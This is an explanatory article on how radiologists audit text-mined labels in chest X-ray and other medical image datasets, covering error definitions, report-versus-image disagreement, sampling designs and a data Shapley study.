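# Expert relabelling of medical image datasets: how radiologists check labels, and what their disagreement means

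## Where image labels come from and how radiologists check them

In expert relabelling, radiologists re-read images from a research dataset and record what they see, so that researchers can compare the new labels with the original ones. Developers use these datasets to train and test AI systems that read medical images. The largest datasets hold hundreds of thousands of images, too many for specialists to label by hand, so their makers used software to extract labels from the reports radiologists had written during patients' care. The software did not examine the images themselves, and many of these text-mined labels do not match them. To learn how many, researchers run an audit, in which radiologists or other experts, called readers, re-read a sample of the images to provide a standard for judging the dataset labels.

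### Chest radiographs, findings and reports

Much of this work concerns the chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, the most common diagnostic X-ray examination. A machine sends a small burst of radiation through the body onto a detector. *Chest X-ray* (2024), a patient guide from the Radiological Society of North America and the American College of Radiology, explains that dense bone absorbs much of the radiation and appears white, while soft tissue appears grey and air appears black. Patients who can stand usually have two pictures taken, one from the back and one from the side. A small cancer may not show up on a chest X-ray, and a blood clot in the lungs cannot be seen.

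*NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) defines a finding as an observation about some part of the body on the image. Common examples are pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), pneumothorax (air in the same space), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air). A finding is not quite a diagnosis. Doctors infer pneumonia, for instance, from the image together with symptoms such as fever. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) acknowledged this but kept pneumonia on its list of labels, for images that suggested an infection.

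The radiologist who writes the report knows more than the image shows. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the routine at one Boston hospital. Radiologists see a short summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and any earlier images, and they dictate the report to speech-recognition software while they read the images. Most reports have a "findings" section, which describes the image, and an "impression", which summarises the most important points. Radiologists write these reports for other doctors. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) points out that they leave out findings that everyone already knows about or that are irrelevant to the referring doctor's question, and that sometimes the whole report is a remark that nothing has changed since last time.

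### How software turned reports into labels

Three public datasets appear throughout the literature on label quality. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) released the first in *ChestX-ray8*, with eight labels, and soon extended it to fourteen and renamed it ChestX-ray14. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR followed in 2019.

| | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | Stanford Hospital, California | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston |
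| Images | 112,120 | 224,316 | 377,110 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 65,240 | 65,379 |
| Part of the report used | Findings and impression | Impression | Impression, or another section if there is none |
| Finding mentioned with doubt | Mention discarded | Label "uncertain" | Label "uncertain" |

Wang and colleagues labelled ChestX-ray14 by first searching each report for disease names with two existing programs, DNorm and MetaMap, and merging the results to miss as few as possible. A keyword search also picks up the many mentions in which a radiologist writes that a disease is absent, so the team wrote rules to remove negated and doubtful mentions. Older tools looked for a word such as "no" within a fixed distance of the disease name, which fails on long lists. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", "effusion" is more than five words from "clear", so a tool with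 a five-word window would miss the negation. The new rules used the grammar of the sentence to apply "clear of" to all three items. Peng and colleagues, largely the same team, published these rules as a program called NegBio.

The CheXpert software works in three stages. It first finds every phrase that refers to one of 14 observations, using a long list of wordings that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention by checking it against rules for doubt, then rules for negation, then further rules for doubt. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. Finally, it merges the mentions of each observation into one label, which is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is doubtful, and negative if all are negated. An observation that the report never mentions is left blank. For consolidation, Irvin and colleagues counted uncertain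 labels in 12.8% of the training studies and positive labels in 6.8%. The uncertain label also covers ambiguous wording, such as "heart size is stable", which could describe either a normal heart or an enlarged one.

The rule-writers disagreed about how to treat doubt. Radiologists often write that they "cannot exclude" a finding. Wang and colleagues list the phrase among their rules for uncertainty, and Irvin and colleagues placed a rule for it ahead of their negation rules, because "exclude" alone would have made the mention negative. Peng and colleagues, however, read "cannot exclude increasing pleural effusions" as a double negation meaning the finding is present, and counted it among the cases their program got wrong. The same words can yield a positive, an uncertain or a discarded mention, depending on whose convention applies.

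The MIMIC-CXR labels come from two programs, NegBio and CheXpert. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran both on the same reports and recorded where the outputs differed. The programs disagreed even on "No Finding", the label for an unremarkable image, 3,906 times in the training set.

Labelling software still makes mistakes with negation. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a MIMIC-CXR report in which the radiologist concluded, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." The CheXpert software labelled the image positive for pneumonia, probably because "No" modifies "consolidation", while "pneumonia" is the object of "suggest". When none of its rules recognises a denial, the software labels the finding positive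 by default. ChestX-ray14 has similar cases. One sample report printed by Wang and colleagues describes the lungs as "clear without infiltrate or effusion", yet the labels include Infiltration (a loose term for hazy density in the lung), though not Effusion.

A radiologist labelled 687 MIMIC-CXR reports by hand and found a denial of pneumonia in 83. According to Johnson and colleagues, the CheXpert software detected 71% of these denials and NegBio 74%, which works out at 24 and 22 missed denials. Some of the missed reports may not have been labelled positive, since the software could have marked pneumonia as uncertain or given it no label.

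Checks of this sort compare labels with the text of reports. Wang and colleagues had two annotators mark the findings in 900 reports without reading the images, and 94.4% of the software's positive labels agreed with the annotators. Oakden-Rayner argues that even if software extracted the findings perfectly, the labels would still miss whatever the reports leave out.

Newer projects use language models instead of hand-written rules. The labelling tool in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) covers 76 kinds of abnormality and was trained on labels produced by a large language model. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 24,434 chest CT reports and compared the labels with those of an existing dataset, with radiologist review of a sample of the conflicts. These models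 should misread fewer negations than hand-written rules do, but they still work from the report, so they cannot recover a finding that the radiologist never wrote down. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), the organisers therefore used GPT-4o only to suggest labels, and three chest radiologists judged the suggestions for each radiograph.

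### Why a good test score can hide bad labels

Developers normally split a dataset in two, train a model on the larger part and test it on the rest. In ChestX-ray14, the same software labelled both parts. Irvin and colleagues called this a problem for anyone using the dataset to compare models. Oakden-Rayner explains that a model can learn to reproduce the flawed labels, and so score well on the test but perform poorly on patients.

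Labelling errors are harder to detect from a model's test score when they coincide with something visible in the image. If the software had mislabelled images at random, no model could predict which ones, and the errors would lower the score. Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues (2019) note in *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* that the "pneumothorax" label in ChestX-ray14 covers both acute cases and treated patients with a chest drain, the tube that lets the trapped air out. In some of these treated patients, the lung may have expanded again. A model that detects the tube will match the label on every such image in the test set, and its score will not show that it has learned to recognise the treatment. The same model could miss the patients who matter most in an emergency department, because they have no tube yet.

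The remedy is to test models against labels from people who looked at the images. Irvin and colleagues used software to label the CheXpert training set but built a test set of 500 studies, each labelled by majority vote of five radiologists. An audit compares a dataset's existing labels with labels made in this way, by people who looked at the images.

### Reference labels and the two-by-two table

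The reference label is the label that an audit treats as correct, and it usually combines several readers' opinions. Many papers call it the gold standard or ground truth, although readers make mistakes too. A label error is a dataset label that differs from the reference label under a stated definition of the finding.

Suppose that radiologists re-read 1,000 images, all of which carry a dataset label for pleural effusion. The numbers here are invented.

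| | Reference: effusion | Reference: no effusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset label positive | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Dataset label negative | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The dataset has 65 label errors: 45 false positives and 20 false negatives. Four measures describe the table.

- Prevalence is the share of all images that have the finding according to the reference: 100 / 1,000 = 10%.
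- Sensitivity is the share of images with the finding that the dataset labels positive: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of images without the finding that the dataset labels negative: 855 / 900 = 95%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive dataset labels that the reference confirms: 80 / 125 = 64%.

Computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". The two have different denominators, so an audit can sometimes measure one but not the other. If the readers see only images with a positive dataset label, they can fill in only the top row of the table. That row is enough to calculate the PPV, but calculating sensitivity also requires counting the 20 missed effusions, which are among the images with a negative label.

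PPV also depends heavily on prevalence. Suppose a rarer finding is present in 100 of 10,000 images, and sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% and 95%. The dataset still labels 80 of the 100 correctly, but 5% of the other 9,900 images now produce 495 false positives, so the PPV drops to 80 / 575, or about 14%. In ChestX-ray14, Baltruschat and colleagues report frequencies from 0.2% for hernia to 17.7% for infiltration, so the same sensitivity and specificity would give very different PPVs for different labels. Those frequencies may also be off, because they come from the dataset labels. In the earlier invented example, counting dataset labels would put the prevalence at 12.5% instead of 10%.

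### The steps of an audit

An audit resembles a study of a medical test, with the dataset label in place of the test result. Medical researchers have long-standing rules for reporting such studies, chiefly *STARD 2015*, which lists 30 items that every report should include. Several of these items apply directly to audits. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, a related article on reporting, highlights the choice of reference standard, whether the people reading the tests were blinded, the handling of missing data, and confidence intervals around the results.

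1. Define the finding: the researchers write down what a reader must see on the image to call the finding present.
2. Draw the sample: they choose the images at random, over-represent rare labels on purpose (an enriched sample), or take images that an algorithm's score marks as suspect (a model-selected sample).
3. Hide information: they decide what to keep from the readers, such as the dataset label or a model's score, a precaution known as blinding.
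4. Collect the readings: several readers label the images, with or without the option of an unsure label, which records that the image does not settle the question.
5. Measure agreement: the researchers calculate how far the readers agree beyond what chance would produce, often as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level.
6. Combine the readings: they derive one reference label per image, by majority vote or by adjudication, in which discussion, further rounds or an additional expert settles the disagreements.
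7. Calculate the rate: they compare the dataset labels with the reference labels, count the label errors, and estimate from the sample how common such errors are in the whole dataset.

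## What counts as a wrong label

How a finding is defined strongly affects how many errors an audit finds. A radiologist's disagreement with a dataset label does not necessarily mean the label is wrong. The label may accurately copy what another doctor wrote, or the two doctors may mean different things by the same word. Before calling a label wrong, an auditor has to say whether it is being judged against the written report, the image or the patient's disease.

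### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | Wrong about the report? | Wrong about the image? | Wrong about the disease? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software misread the report | A denial of pneumonia becomes a pneumonia label | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| The radiologist left the finding out of the report | Nobody mentions an enlarged heart in an intensive-care patient | No | Yes | Usually |
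| The two sides define the finding differently | One radiologist calls worn joints in an old patient normal, another does not | No | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition |
| The image does not settle the matter | A faint shadow could be infection or partly collapsed lung | No | Nobody can tell | Only other evidence can show |

Misread reports are the least controversial errors, since the label contradicts the text it came from. They probably account for many of the bad labels in the older datasets, because in the audit by Rafferty and colleagues, the written reports mostly matched the radiologists' reading rather than the dataset label. Newer software makes fewer of these mistakes. Yamagishi had radiologists label 100 chest CT reports by hand and scored other labels against theirs using F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV. The existing dataset labels scored 93.8%,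 and a majority vote of three language models scored 96.0%. All the labels in that test were based on the report text, so a set of labels could score perfectly and still contradict the scans.

*Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020) compared labels from brain MRI reports with labels from the scans themselves in 500 cases. The report labels rarely included a finding that the scan lacked, but they missed many that it showed, including haemorrhages. Most of these findings were missed because the report didn't mention them, and few because the scan was interpreted differently.

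Researchers have to decide whether a finding that the radiologist's report doesn't mention should count as absent. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (Durugöl, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on abdominal CT scans whose labels distinguish "absent" from "unmentioned". The model scored 92.3 out of 100 with the unmentioned findings excluded and 88.9 with them counted as absent. Part of that drop may come from findings that the model detected and the radiologist did not record, although the unmentioned cases may also be harder.

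Occasionally the radiologist misses the finding altogether. For *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020), researchers ran one algorithm on the images and another on the reports of 20,000 chest X-ray studies, looking for cases where the image suggested a pneumothorax but the report did not. A radiologist reviewed the flagged cases and confirmed nine missed pneumothoraces.

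Differences of definition are harder to spot, because nobody has misread anything. Yamagishi found that GPT-5.4 agreed with 96.4% of the existing labels overall, but with only 79.4% of those for lymphadenopathy, or enlarged lymph nodes. Some of the disputed reports mentioned only small nodes. These reports were labelled positive in the dataset but not by the language model, and no written rule set a minimum node size. People reading images also disagree over definitions. *CheXthought* (2026) collected 47,297 readings of 22,712 chest X-rays, each read at least twice, and concluded that ambiguous label definitions caused more of the disagreement than the rarity of the findings did.

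A more precise definition will not help when the image is inconclusive. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) counts how often the five readers of CheXpert's 500 test studies were unanimous. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), all five said "present" in 32 studies and "absent" in 200. The readers disagreed on the other 268, but the majority vote still labelled each one as present or absent. Vote counts alone do not show how many of these disagreements came from inconclusive images and how many from readers defining atelectasis differently.

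### One audit under two rules

Oakden-Rayner's 2019 audit shows how much an audit's result can depend on its definition of a wrong label. Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist, was the only person who read the images. She later reprinted the published version in her doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021).

She began with ChestX-ray14, whose makers had not explicitly defined their labels. She looked through about 100 images from each class to learn what the labels seemed to mean, then drew 50 other images per class at random. She judged only whether each of these showed the finding on its label, so she marked an image labelled cardiomegaly as either "cardiomegaly" or "not cardiomegaly".

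She answered under two rules. Under the permissive rule, she accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding. A vague shadow at the base of the lung would pass as an effusion or a consolidation, but not as a mass. The clinical rule was stricter and closer to what a radiologist would normally report. The table gives the PPV under each rule, alongside the PPV that Wang and colleagues had reported for their text mining.

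| Dataset label | Permissive rule | Clinical rule | Text mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernia | 94% | 78% | – |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pleural thickening | 84% | 52% | – |
| Consolidation | 80% | 66% | – |
| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 76% | 40% | – |
| Nodule | 76% | 64% | 96% |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Pleural effusion | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Cardiomegaly | 70% | 52% | 100% |
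| Infiltration | 66% | 36% | 74% |
| Mass | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 46% | 26% | – |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | – |

For infiltration, 17 of the 50 labels were wrong under the permissive rule and 32 under the clinical one. Over all 15 classes, the percentages work out to 225 wrong labels out of 750 under the permissive rule and 354 under the clinical one. The images, labels and reader were the same both times, so the 129 additional errors came only from the stricter rule. Neither total estimates the error rate of the whole dataset, because a rare label such as hernia contributed as many images as a common one. The choice of rule mattered most for hazy or subtle findings such as oedema and atelectasis. It made no difference for pneumothorax and little for pleural effusion.

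The text-mining column measures agreement with the text of reports from a separate collection, Open-i. A cardiomegaly label can therefore have a PPV of 100% by that test and 52% by Oakden-Rayner's, and both figures can be correct. She took the gap as a sign that the software had read the reports well but that the reports described the images incompletely. The comparison is only suggestive, because the reports and the images came from different collections.

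Her second dataset, MURA, contains 40,561 X-rays of the arm, hand and shoulder from Stanford Hospital. Radiologists had labelled each study "normal" or "abnormal" themselves, without software, while writing their usual reports. Oakden-Rayner re-read 714 randomly chosen studies without knowing these labels. Across the whole sample, the labels had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%.

| Abnormality found on re-reading | Sensitivity of the MURA label | Specificity |
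|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 92% | 98% |
| Hardware, such as a joint replacement | 85% | 98% |
| Degenerative joint disease | 60% | 82% |
| Other | 82% | 97% |

The labels were least reliable for degenerative joint disease, the wear that comes with age. They missed more abnormal studies in the parts of the arm where such wear was common. Sensitivity was 63% for wrists, compared with 94% for elbows. MURA's makers had not specified what "abnormal" meant, and they told Oakden-Rayner privately that many of the radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. If so, a radiologist who labelled an 80-year-old's mild arthritis as normal was correct by that standard, though a reader who counts all arthritis as abnormal would record an error. The dataset does not include ages, so nobody outside Stanford can check this explanation. It also would not account for the shoulder studies,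 where specificity was only 64% and most of the supposedly abnormal shoulders showed no abnormality she could identify.

MURA's developers had done their own check but missed the problem. They reviewed the reports of 100 studies labelled abnormal, found degenerative disease in 35, and listed it among the dataset's abnormalities. This gives the impression that the abnormal label covers joint disease, but the missed cases were among the studies labelled normal, which the developers had not reviewed.

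The ChestX-ray14 half of the audit has a similar limitation because Oakden-Rayner checked only the labels each image already had and did not count missed findings. She noticed many unlabelled hernias while browsing, although the existing hernia labels were nearly always right. She also knew which label she was checking each time she looked at an image. With 50 images per class, the percentages are rough. A PPV of 66%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 78%. The public images are also compressed, and the heart often appeared as a solid white shape that hid anything behind it.

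The largest reservation is that one person read all the images. Oakden-Rayner acknowledged that her labels were not fully accurate and that other radiologists would differ, especially on ambiguous findings. She used the permissive rule partly for this reason, to count doubtful cases in the dataset's favour. The PPVs under that rule are therefore lenient estimates, and a second radiologist with a different idea of "plausible" could make them higher or lower.

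### Three hard cases

The pneumothorax label also covers patients already treated with a chest drain, as Baltruschat and colleagues noted. In the audit, about 80% of the positive pneumothorax images showed a drain, often with no trapped air visible. Oakden-Rayner conceded that such a patient technically "has a pneumothorax", and the PPV of 90% includes these cases. The PPV fell to 60% among images without a drain, but there were only about ten of these. Under a rule requiring visible air outside the lung, many of the drain images would also have been errors.

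*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), which Oakden-Rayner co-wrote, reports that a model did far worse on images without drains than its overall score suggested. Later studies measured this gap with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites an earlier result on ChestX-ray14 of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without, and reports 0.85 and 0.77 from one of its own tests. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found a smaller gap on the same dataset with a different kind of model, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

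The emphysema label fails for a different reason. Pulmonary emphysema is a disease that destroys the air sacs of the lung. Subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin, often after an injury or an operation. In the audit, 86% of the images labelled emphysema showed air under the skin. The software had almost certainly matched the word "emphysema" and ignored the adjective. These labels are wrong even under a permissive rule, which accepts faint signs of the labelled disease but not signs of a different condition. If the dataset's makers had defined the label as "emphysema of any kind", nearly all 50 would have been correct, but the label would have been useless for studying lung disease.

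Pneumonia is the hardest of the three. ChestX-ray14 has separate labels for pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration, and Oakden-Rayner argued that doctors can rarely tell these apart from an image without clinical information. She found no pattern that explained which of these labels an image had. Her PPV for pneumonia, 60% or 50% depending on the rule, therefore does not separate labels that are inconsistent with the image from labels that cannot be confirmed from it. An auditor could separate the two by asking, for example, whether any abnormal density is visible in the lung, but would then no longer be judging whether the patient has pneumonia.

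### Measuring the gap between reports and images

Several studies have compared reports with images without using labelling software, by having radiologists label both. Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, gave 1,000 chest X-ray studies to two groups of radiologists, one of which saw only the images and the other only the reports. The image group recorded 186 medical devices and foreign bodies, and the report group recorded 81. The image group confirmed 98% of those 81, so the reports were usually right about the devices they mentioned, but they omitted more than half of those seen on the images. The reporting radiologists had mostly left out findings described in the study as "non-actionable", such as catheters, old changes and wear in the spine.

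Consolidation was found more often in the reports (257 cases) than on the images (143). Agreement was even worse for cardiomegaly. The radiologists reading images found 121 enlarged hearts and those reading reports found 37, with only about 13 cases on both lists. Olatunji and colleagues also ran the CheXpert software on the reports. It labelled 240 of them positive for cardiomegaly, but the radiologists reading the same text confirmed only about 32. For this finding, the software misread many reports, and the reports themselves often did not match the images.

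In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared two sets of labels for the CheXpert test set. Five radiologists had labelled the images without seeing the reports, and another radiologist labelled the "impression" section of each report without seeing the image. For the eight most common labels, the average kappa between the two sets was 0.31 to 0.43, depending on how the team counted uncertain labels.

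| Label | Positive on image, negative in report | Negative on image, positive in report |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it) | 223 | 5 |
| Cardiomegaly | 101 | 15 |
| Lung opacity | 100 | 50 |
| Atelectasis | 75 | 31 |
| Oedema | 26 | 49 |
| Pleural effusion | 11 | 65 |

A radiologist on the team examined the disagreements and found several causes. The 223 cases in the top row probably reflect only a difference of definition in the labelling instructions. The person reading reports had to mark only the most specific finding, so a report that mentioned cardiomegaly got no label for the broader category, while the people reading images marked both. The missing cardiomegaly labels look more like omissions from the reports. Radiologists in intensive care see a new X-ray of the same patient every day or so and do not keep repeating that the heart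 is large. Some had mentioned it in the "findings" section but not in the impression.

Radiologists' reports recorded effusion and oedema more often than readings of the image alone, because the reporting radiologist could compare the image with earlier ones. A phrase such as "decreased pulmonary edema" implies that some fluid remains, but a reader who sees only the current image may judge the amount too small to count.

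Jain and colleagues also tested the CheXpert software on the same reports. Its average F1 against the image labels was 0.54, within the 0.47 to 0.56 range of the radiologist who read the reports. On these findings, the radiologist did about as well as hand-written rules, and most of the disagreement with the image labels came from differences between report and image. Some of this disagreement was systematic rather than random, since a simple formula could correct it. When the team used all 14 of the software's labels to predict each image label, the average F1 rose to 0.65, and the F1 for enlarged cardiomediastinum rose from 0.20 to 0.67.

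The newest paired measurement gave similar results. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists label 650 X-rays from Cambridge hospitals without the reports, and label the reports without the images. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Across 12 types of finding, the reports were negative for 469 of the 794 findings that the radiologists saw on the images (59%). The radiologists called the image negative for 245 of the 618 findings in the reports (40%).

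For consolidation, reading reports consistently did not make their labels match those from the images. The two radiologists agreed almost perfectly on which reports described it, with a kappa of 0.94, but the kappa between report labels and image labels was only about 0.22. Report labels also depend on which section is read. When the radiologists labelled the findings and impression sections of 735 MIMIC-CXR reports separately, the labels from the two sections agreed with an average kappa of 0.31 on the four most common findings. All the readers in this study came from one hospital group, and other radiologists might label the same cases differently.

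*RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* asked radiologists to judge each image's list of report-derived labels as a whole. For 619 of 1,000 images, at least two of the three readers did not fully agree with the list. The test was strict because one doubtful label was enough to spoil a list, and "agree mostly" counted as disagreement because the readers had not used the two answers consistently. Many of the images were also chosen to include several findings, so the 62% is a poor guide to how often any single label is wrong.

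### Can someone who sees only the image judge a diagnosis?

In all of these comparisons, a reader who sees only the image may be the wrong judge. Without the history and earlier images that the reporting radiologist had, an auditor may "correct" a diagnosis that was right. If a label is supposed to record whether the patient had pneumonia, the report is probably the better source. The Cambridge readers' answers fit this view. They marked 248 findings as uncertain when labelling images and only 80 when labelling reports, where the radiologist had often resolved the doubt with other information.

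Oakden-Rayner accepted that a label of pneumonia or consolidation may be more likely in a patient with a fever. But she replied that the labels exist to train systems that analyse images, and such a system can learn only from the image, so it cannot learn a label that depends on the fever. Jain and colleagues point out that clinical history can also bias a radiologist towards reporting a condition that another radiologist, looking at the image alone, does not see.

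The reply is sound for a model that receives only the image and has to report what is visible there, but weaker for a system that also reads the patient's notes. Fytas and colleagues decline to call either kind of label superior. They think image labels suit a test of what can be seen on the X-ray, and report labels suit a test of whether a model matches the interpretation that guided the patient's care. Image-only readers who audit ChestX-ray14 can therefore show that a pneumonia label describes the image poorly, but to show that the patient had no pneumonia they would need evidence from outside both the image and the report, such as a CT scan.

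Another option is to avoid labels that need a diagnosis. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* used pneumothorax, nodules and masses, fractures, and airspace opacities, partly because it could evaluate its models on these without additional clinical data. "Airspace opacity" describes a white area in the lung, whether infection, fluid or blood caused it. Radiologists can still disagree about such labels. In the RSNA project, individual radiologists matched the majority least well on airspace opacity, with a kappa of 0.48, while most other findings were above 0.74.

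## Which images are re-read: random, enriched and model-selected samples

Even with a fixed definition of an error, the share of wrong labels an audit finds depends on which images the readers see. In one study, three radiologists re-read two sets of 100 chest X-rays from the same collection of 2,000. They found 20 wrong labels in the set drawn at random and 65 in the set an algorithm had picked because its images seemed to harm a model trained on them.

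### Three kinds of sample

In a random sample, every image in the dataset has the same chance of selection, so the share of wrong labels in the sample estimates the share in the dataset. If readers find 20 errors in 200 random images, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. Random samples work poorly for rare findings. Only 0.2% of the images in ChestX-ray14 have a hernia label, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two, too few to judge the hernia labels.

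An enriched sample includes more images with rare labels than a random sample would. Oakden-Rayner's sample of 50 images per class was enriched in this way. Researchers know how much they over-represented each label, so they can correct for it when they calculate an overall rate. Without that correction, an enriched sample supports conclusions about each label separately but not about the dataset as a whole.

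A large re-reading of ChestX-ray14 illustrates the difference. For a competition on detecting pneumonia, the Radiological Society of North America had radiologists re-read about 30,000 of its images and mark any opacity that looked like pneumonia. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) compares the results for 26,684 images with the original dataset labels. I calculated the percentages below from the paper's counts.

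| Dataset label | Images | Pneumonia-like opacity on re-reading | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 808 | 367 | 45% |
| Consolidation or infiltration, but not pneumonia | 12,539 | 3,988 | 32% |
| Other diseases only | 6,668 | 1,101 | 17% |
| No finding | 6,669 | 556 | 8% |

Bernhardt and colleagues describe the competition images as randomly sampled, but their counts suggest otherwise. The first two rows make up half of the images and the other two a quarter each, which looks like a quota. Pneumonia labels are also about three times as common here as in ChestX-ray14 as a whole. If the organisers drew images at random within each group, the percentage in each row is still a fair estimate for that group. Fewer than half of the images labelled "pneumonia" had a matching opacity, and 8% of those labelled "no finding" had an opacity that the label missed. But the overall share of images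 with an opacity, 23%, does not estimate how common such opacities are in ChestX-ray14.

In a model-selected sample, an algorithm scores how suspect each label is, and readers see only the images with the most suspect labels. The dataset's error rate can't be calculated from this sample, because the other images had no chance of selection and the sample contains no information about their errors. The confirmed errors do give a minimum rate. If readers confirm 65 wrong labels in a collection of 2,000, at least 3% of the labels are wrong. The share of suspect labels that readers confirm as wrong also shows how well the algorithm finds errors, which is usually what its developers want to know.

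### The data Shapley study

The figures of 20 and 65 come from Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*. The Shapley value is a concept from game theory, where it is a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In this study the players are training images and the winnings are a model's accuracy. An image's value depends on how much the accuracy changes when the image joins the training set, taken over every possible set of other images. For image $i$ in a training set of $n$ images, the value is

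$$v_i = \sum_{S} \frac{A(S + i) - A(S)}{\binom{n-1}{s}}$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of other images, including the empty set. $A(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on $S$ alone, and $s$ is the number of images in $S$. The numerator is the change in accuracy from adding image $i$. The denominator is the number of sets of the same size as $S$, so that small and large training sets count equally.

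In an invented example, a model has three training images, A, B and C. It is 50% accurate with no training, 60% with A or B alone, and 70% with both. Adding C changes these accuracies as follows.

| Other images in the training set | Without C | With C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A | 60% | 56% | −4 |
| B | 60% | 58% | −2 |
| A and B | 70% | 64% | −6 |

Two of the sets contain one image, so the formula divides their changes by two, and the total is 0 − 2 − 1 − 6 = −9. Dividing by three, the number of training images, gives an average effect of −3 percentage points. The formula omits this division because it does not affect the ranking. Image C makes the model worse, and a wrong label is one possible reason.

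With 2,000 images, the number of sets to try for each image has more than 600 digits, so Tang and colleagues estimated the values from random samples of sets. They also skipped the calculation for large sets, where adding one more image makes almost no difference.

The researchers drew their 2,000 images from ChestX-ray14 and enriched the sample so that 200 (10%) had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% in the full dataset. An existing neural network, CheXNet, converted each image into 1,024 numbers, and a simple statistical model (logistic regression) learned to predict the pneumonia label from those numbers. The researchers measured this model's accuracy on another 500 images, half of them labelled pneumonia. Those 500 labels were also text-mined, so a wrong label could receive a high value if the same mistake was common among them.

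Three radiologists, all co-authors, then re-read the 100 images with the lowest Shapley values, the 100 with the highest and 100 drawn at random from the 2,000. They did not know the dataset labels or the Shapley values, and they could answer "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" or "unsure". The majority vote became the reference label, and the team left out images without an agreed label.

| | 100 lowest values | 100 highest values | 100 random |
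|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pneumonia in the dataset | 13 | 100 | 5 |
| Wrong labels | 65 | 22 | 20 |
| Wrongly labelled pneumonia | 13 | 22 | 4 |
| Wrongly labelled no pneumonia | 52 | 0 | 16 |

Low values were good at identifying blatant errors. Of the 52 low-valued images wrongly labelled "no pneumonia", 50 showed an abnormal opacity in the lung. Of the 13 wrongly labelled "pneumonia", 11 were completely normal. But a low value does not prove that a label is wrong. About 41% of the 2,000 images had a negative value, roughly twice the share of wrong labels in the random set, so many correctly labelled images must also have had negative values.

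High-valued images can also be mislabelled. All 100 of the highest-valued images had a pneumonia label, probably because such labels were scarce in the training data but made up half of those in the 500 images used to measure accuracy. The radiologists rejected 22 of the 100 labels. All 22 images showed some abnormality, such as a mass, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the model could not tell these abnormalities from pneumonia. The high-valued images had about as many errors as the random ones, but the comparison is uneven because 95 of the random images were labelled "no pneumonia". For pneumonia labels alone, 22 errors in 100 is a good result, given that Oakden-Rayner had rejected 40% to 50% of the pneumonia labels she checked.

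### Why 65% is not an error rate for the dataset

The 65 errors measure how well Shapley values find wrong labels. A formula from Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, separates this from the quality of the dataset:

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the share of wrong labels among the selected images, $\pi$ is their share in the whole collection, $f$ is the fraction of images selected, and $c$ is the fraction of all wrong labels that are in the selection. For the 100 lowest-valued images out of 2,000, $\theta$ is 65% and $f$ is 5%. The estimate of $\pi$ from the random set is about 20%. These values give a $c$ of about 16%, which leaves about 335 wrong labels among the remaining 1,900 images. These figures are rough because the estimate of $\pi$ is based on 20 errors in 100 images and has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%.

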